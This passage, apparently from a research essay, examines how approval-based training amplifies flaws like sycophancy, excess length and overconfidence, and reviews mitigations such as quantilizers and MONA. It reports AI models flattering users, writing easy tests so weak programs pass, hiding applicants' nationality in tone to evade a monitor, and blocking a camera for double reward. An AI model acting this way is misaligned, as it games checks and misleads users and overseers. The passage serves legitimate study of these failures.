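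These figures measure only how often models agree. Without the raters' preferences on the same prompts, a rate of 9 or 25 percent could reflect amplification, copying, or a strong preference that other training has partly suppressed. The rate also depends on what information the model has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

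### Length

Studies of length come closer to comparing a preference in the data with its effect on the trained model. Park and colleagues (2024) noted in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that preferred answers in common datasets are only slightly longer than rejected ones, but models trained on those datasets with direct preference optimization write much longer answers. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer outputs. When they rewarded only length, they reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting model on the usual evaluations.

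Even with both measurements, it's hard to say what copying would look like, because length is a matter of degree. In the data that Ferrara and colleagues collected from real raters, longer answers won about 73 percent of comparisons, and training raised a small model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens. Suppose half of the original answers were short and half were long, and a policy that copied the raters would give long answers 73 percent of the time. If short answers averaged 80 tokens and long ones 498, copying alone would raise the average to 385. If they averaged 193 and 385, the model would have to give long answers every time to reach that average. The two published results are therefore consistent with both pure copying and complete maximization.

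The 73 percent figure probably also overstates how much raters like length for its own sake, because people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test usually preferred the shorter of two otherwise similar answers.

The length of a current assistant's answers reflects its developer's decisions as well as its raters' tastes. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to give shorter and more direct answers, according to van Weelie (2026) in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*.

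### Confidence

A model can be overconfident in its wording or in its probabilities. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied wording, looking at both people's preferences and models' behavior. In datasets used for preference training, people's choices were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. The models tested seldom expressed uncertainty on their own, even when they were wrong. When asked to state their confidence, they were wrong in an average of 47 percent of the answers they gave confidently. The preferences and the behavior both favor confident wording, but the study doesn't establish how often models would hedge if they only copied the raters.

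A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it rates 60 percent likely to be right are right 60 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and much less so after later training. The later training used demonstrations as well as approval, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval.

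Maximizing approval could damage calibration even if raters did not penalize hedging. Suppose a model gives the first of two answers 60 percent of the time, and that answer is correct 60 percent of the time. If training scores the first answer 0.405 higher than the second, its share rises to about 84 percent at β = 3. The answer is still correct only 60 percent of the time, so the model has become overconfident without learning anything false.

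The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often dropped correct answers when challenged, even after declaring high confidence in them. A response can also be both overconfident and too agreeable. In its study of personal guidance, for example, Anthropic counts a response as sycophantic when Claude has heard one side of a relationship and declares that the other person is "definitely gaslighting" the user.

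### Before and after preference training

Some researchers object that these habits come from earlier stages of training. Models first learn from human text, in which people often agree with one another, and then from demonstrations of helpful and friendly answers. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. They added that reinforcement learning should have removed the behavior if the reward model had strongly penalized it, but the behavior persisted.

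*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection on three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. The Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT measures habits such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing.

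| Test and model | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
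| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it plays a secondary role and that most sycophancy is in place before it starts, which seems right for these models. This is consistent with the theory of amplification, which requires a flaw that the model already produces, but it is evidence against attributing all of an assistant's sycophancy to its raters.

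The average is small, but results varied by model. All three scores rose for OLMo 3, and none rose for SmolLM3. Small changes near the top of the scale can also matter. When Tülu 3's score on the opinion test rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent, the share of answers that did not side with the user fell by almost half, from 15.2 to 8.0 percent.

Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. On average, demonstrations and preference data produced it about equally in two of the model families, but preference data produced it more strongly in OLMo 3, the family whose scores all rose. The models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples, and the researchers take this as a sign that demonstrations contributed more. But counting examples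 may not be a fair comparison, because preference training exaggerates differences between answers and can have a larger effect with fewer examples.

Approval may also have had an influence through the demonstrations, because many were written by other companies' models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. The preference stage also didn't always test human approval, since GPT-4o judged many of the answers in Tülu 3's preference data.

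After preference training, OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. This stage involved no approval, yet the model's agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points, the largest late increase. The study has no explanation for the rise and no data on which answers people preferred on these prompts, so it shows when sycophancy rose and fell, but not how sycophantic a model would be if it only copied people's preferences.

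## Ways of using approval that amplify errors less

A developer who can't stop raters from liking the magnifying-glass story can still limit how strongly their approval shapes the model, most simply by optimizing for it less.

### Capping how common an output can become

Best-of-n returns one of n sampled outputs, so the chance that it returns an output with a given flaw is at most n times the chance that a single sample has it. Best-of-2 can therefore at most double the share of outputs with that flaw.

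A *quantilizer* directly caps how much more likely any output can become. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to a maximizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score and samples at random from the top fraction q. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. With q = 1/2, a flaw in 5 percent of the base policy's outputs can appear in at most 10 percent of the quantilizer's, however much raters like it.

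The cap also limits improvement. The quality figures in the table below hold if scores are accurate and quality follows a normal distribution. The last column applies if, instead, 5 percent of the base policy's outputs are flawed and those outputs always score highest.

| Method | Average gain in quality, in standard deviations | Share of flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 9.8% |
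| Random choice from the top half | 0.80 | 10% |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 40% |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 1.75 | 50% |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 99.4% |
| Random choice from the top hundredth | 2.67 | 100% |

Much of the improvement from best-of-n comes at small n. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), even perfect selection from n normally distributed outputs gains at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations, while the cap on a flaw grows in proportion to n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n outscores a single draw from the base policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, a limit that is already 80 percent at n = 4.

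The same cap applies to good answers. If the base policy explained the moon illusion correctly only 5 percent of the time, choosing from the top half could raise that to at most 10 percent. But an error that scores badly can disappear completely. Suppose instead that the story made up 20 percent of outputs and the rest were correct explanations, which scored higher. The top half would then contain only correct explanations.

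A limit on KL divergence protects less because it restricts how far the policy moves on average without capping how much more likely any particular output can become. Choosing from the top half of outputs produces a KL divergence of ln(2), or 0.69 nats, from the base policy. Another policy with the same divergence could raise a flaw from 5 percent of outputs to about 45 percent.

The difference is greatest for rare outputs with enormous scores. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy could turn a one-in-a-billion output into a one-in-100 output with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer choosing from the top half would produce that output with a probability of at most two in a billion. Still, limiting the damage doesn't guarantee improvement. When Kwa and colleagues simulated adding extremely heavy-tailed errors to outputs' true quality, best-of-n produced no significant gain in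 quality for any n up to 65,536.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Taylor's main result is that a quantilizer causes, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm that the score leaves out as the base policy does, so choosing from the top tenth can increase that harm at most tenfold. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a useful guarantee of this kind requires a limit on how much the scores can underrate an output, but not on how much they can overrate one. Without a limit on underrating, overrated and underrated outputs can cancel out in the base policy's average, while the top fraction contains mostly overrated ones.

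Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score was misleading. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations. They outperformed agents trained to maximize the score on all three tasks. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations on only one task, which involved a hopping robot. On the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

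*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a grid where some tiles gave a true reward of 0.9 and one faulty tile appeared to give 1 but actually gave 0. A standard reinforcement learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. Quantilizers observed a similar reward but earned a much higher true reward, although their results varied more. The best quantilizer setting depended on the number of good tiles, which a developer might not know in advance.

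Choosing q is just as hard in approval training. If the base policy told the magnifying-glass story 20 percent of the time, a q of 1/3 would keep the story from rising above the raters' 60 percent preference for it. But if the base policy told it 30 percent of the time, the same q would let it rise to as much as 90 percent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also point out in *MONA* (2025) that choosing the right base distribution is difficult. And caps multiply over repeated choices. If a model chooses each of ten replies from the top half, a particular sequence of replies can become up to 1,024 times as likely.

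### Restoring copying

Preference-matching regularization, which Xiao and colleagues propose, aims to reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. It replaces the usual penalty with a term that depends only on the policy's own probabilities:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The average of $-\ln\pi$ is the policy's *entropy*, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. In the moon example, the best policy tells the story 60 percent of the time. There, the story's 0.405 advantage in score offsets the difference in the second term, ln(0.6) − ln(0.4), so moving probability in either direction gains nothing. The base policy doesn't appear in the objective, so its probabilities no longer affect the result.

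Matching raters' preferences removes the amplification that comes from maximization, but also the benefits. If raters preferred the correct explanation 60 percent of the time, the model would still give the wrong one in 40 percent of its answers. The usual objective would reduce that to 0.4 percent at β = 10. Matching can also triple the error, if the base policy tells the story only 20 percent of the time and raters prefer it 60 percent of the time.

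Another difficulty is that, when applied to whole texts, the formula gives each possible text its own share of the probability, so an explanation that can be worded in twice as many ways gets twice the weight. Nonsense could dominate for the same reason, because there are far more random strings than sentences. Xiao and colleagues' practical version considers only answers that resemble natural language.

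They tested that version on two models. For Llama-2-7B, the average divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 nats under standard training to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. More than half of the mismatch remained in both cases. The test also measured only agreement with a reward model, which may have had errors itself.

### Penalizing a known flaw

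If developers know which flaw they want to prevent, they can correct for it and leave the rest of the scores alone. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief. Training subtracts $\lambda$ from the score of every answer that agrees, where

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

As before, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average over its other answers. The penalty keeps agreement at exactly the base policy's rate if training would otherwise make it more common, and is zero if training would make it rarer. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so training still favors clearer answers within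 each group.

If the user believes the magnifying-glass story, the penalty is 0.405 at any β, and the story stays at 20 percent of outputs. In the earlier case where one version of the story in a hundred scores very high, the right penalty depends on β. It is zero at β = 1 or β = 2, 0.47 at β = 3 and 0.85 at β = 4. A developer who chose the penalty in a trial run at β = 1 or 2 would set it to zero and have no protection in a full run at β = 3 or 4.

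The method needs a detector for agreement and a way to tell that the user's belief is false. The detector might be another language model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. But agreement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that support the user. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes and that the policy may learn to exploit them.

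Even a good detector may not be enough. Suppose it misses one in ten versions of the magnifying-glass story, and raters like those versions as much as the rest. With a penalty of 0.405, the detected versions gain nothing from training, but the missed ones keep their full advantage. At β = 10, the story would still rise from 20 percent of outputs to about 62 percent, compared with 94 percent without a penalty.

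Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. They also suggest using one penalty for all prompts, which would take less computation than calculating one for each. This would keep average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

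### Using several reward models

A single reward model may give an answer a very high score by mistake. Several models trained separately are less likely to make the same mistake, so developers can average their scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) examines this approach for both best-of-n and PPO. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a related pessimistic method for best-of-n.

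If three reward models score an answer that cites an invented study at 6, 1 and 0.5, using the lowest score removes most of the answer's advantage. But if all three score the magnifying-glass story above the correct explanation, by 0.39, 0.41 and 0.42, the story still gets the higher score. The models agree because they all learned from raters who liked the story, so their agreement is not evidence that it is true.

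Like better data, averaging can increase the rater error in the selected outputs. In the earlier example of this effect, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the average quality of the best of 100 outputs from 1.77 to 1.97 and its average rater error from 0.89 to 0.98.

Reward models may disagree about an excellent answer because their training data contained nothing like it. Using the lowest score as a precaution would then favor a familiar but worse answer, which could reinforce raters' existing taste for familiar text.

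### Can the overseer correct mistakes as they appear?

Supporters of approval-directed systems sometimes reply that an overseer can watch a system and correct it whenever it starts to exploit a mistake. Amplification can make this easier by making the flaw more noticeable. A user may enjoy one flattering answer, but a developer who sees flattery in thousands of conversations will suspect a problem. OpenAI noticed the increased flattery in GPT-4o within days.

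Farquhar and colleagues call this approach "patching" and say it works only if the overseer can detect the bad behavior. They also warn that training against an imperfect monitor can make the remaining bad behavior harder to find. For example, if overseers penalize only obvious flattery, subtler flattery may take its place.

New comparisons of the policy's own outputs can correct a reward model that mispredicts what raters prefer. But if the raters themselves prefer the magnifying-glass story, the new comparisons will contain the same mistake, and further rounds of training can compound it. Suppose each round uses β = 1, starts from the latest policy and measures the KL penalty from that policy. Three rounds then raise the story's share from 20 to 46 percent, as a single round at β = 3 would.

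The new comparisons may also contain little information about the alternative. Once the policy produces the story 94 percent of the time, only about 11 percent of randomly drawn pairs contain both explanations. In most of the others, raters choose between two versions of the story. Even if they learned the truth, they would have few chances to favor the correct explanation unless developers added it to the comparisons.

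### Approving one step at a time

Some mistaken approval depends on something the model did earlier. For example, an assistant might advise a user to zoom in when photographing the low moon, then present the enlarged photograph as evidence for the false claim that the atmosphere magnifies the moon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, approval of the second message also makes the first more likely, because the first helped to earn that approval.

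MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes that connection by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The advice about zooming in would become more common only if the overseer thought it was good advice. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

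In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem, then a program, and earned a reward when the program passed those tests. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write very easy tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

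In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality. In the third task, a simple grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera so it could collect a reward twice, while the MONA agent behaved as intended.

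MONA's results depend on what the overseer approves. The podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA didn't produce easy tests, since those are also correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the grader slightly favored more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If the grader had slightly favored easy tests instead, MONA would presumably have learned to write them.

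MONA also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model being trained learned to convey nationality to that copy. For similar reasons, Farquhar and colleagues are wary of showing overseers the consequences of an action before they rate it, which others have proposed as a way to reduce sycophancy. Seeing the consequences might help raters notice a bad answer, but it could also lead them to reward a hidden strategy that produced a good-looking result.

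Overseers can make the same mistake when they imagine an outcome. Filan described an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. An overseer may approve the first paragraph because they imagine the finished book selling well, without realizing that it will be propaganda. Lindner accepted that a policy exploiting this could do well under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find one.

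MONA doesn't help with a single answer about the moon, because the rater approves the story as soon as it appears and there are no later rewards to cut off. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve this kind of sycophancy. It may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. For current systems, they recommend closer monitoring instead of MONA.

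### Using checks where they exist

When a program can check an answer, developers can rely less on approval. They could reject every answer that fails the check and let raters choose among the rest, or they could add a bonus to the score of each answer that passes. If a reliable check added 1 point to the correct explanation of the moon illusion, the story's advantage of 0.405 would become a disadvantage of 0.595. At β = 10, the story's share would fall from 20 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

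The check has to be accurate, since models also learn to exploit checkers' mistakes. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward based on objective correctness still favors false answers, the check was specified incorrectly. Developers can then look for the faulty rule and fix it, whereas a rater's misconception may not correspond to any obvious rule in the code.

For most prompts, a program can check only part of the answer. It might confirm the moon's apparent width but miss a misleading explanation of the number, and approval would still determine which kind of explanation becomes more common. Wen and colleagues' control experiment showed that rewarding correct answers does not make a model's arguments convincing, so developers who want good explanations still need someone to judge them.
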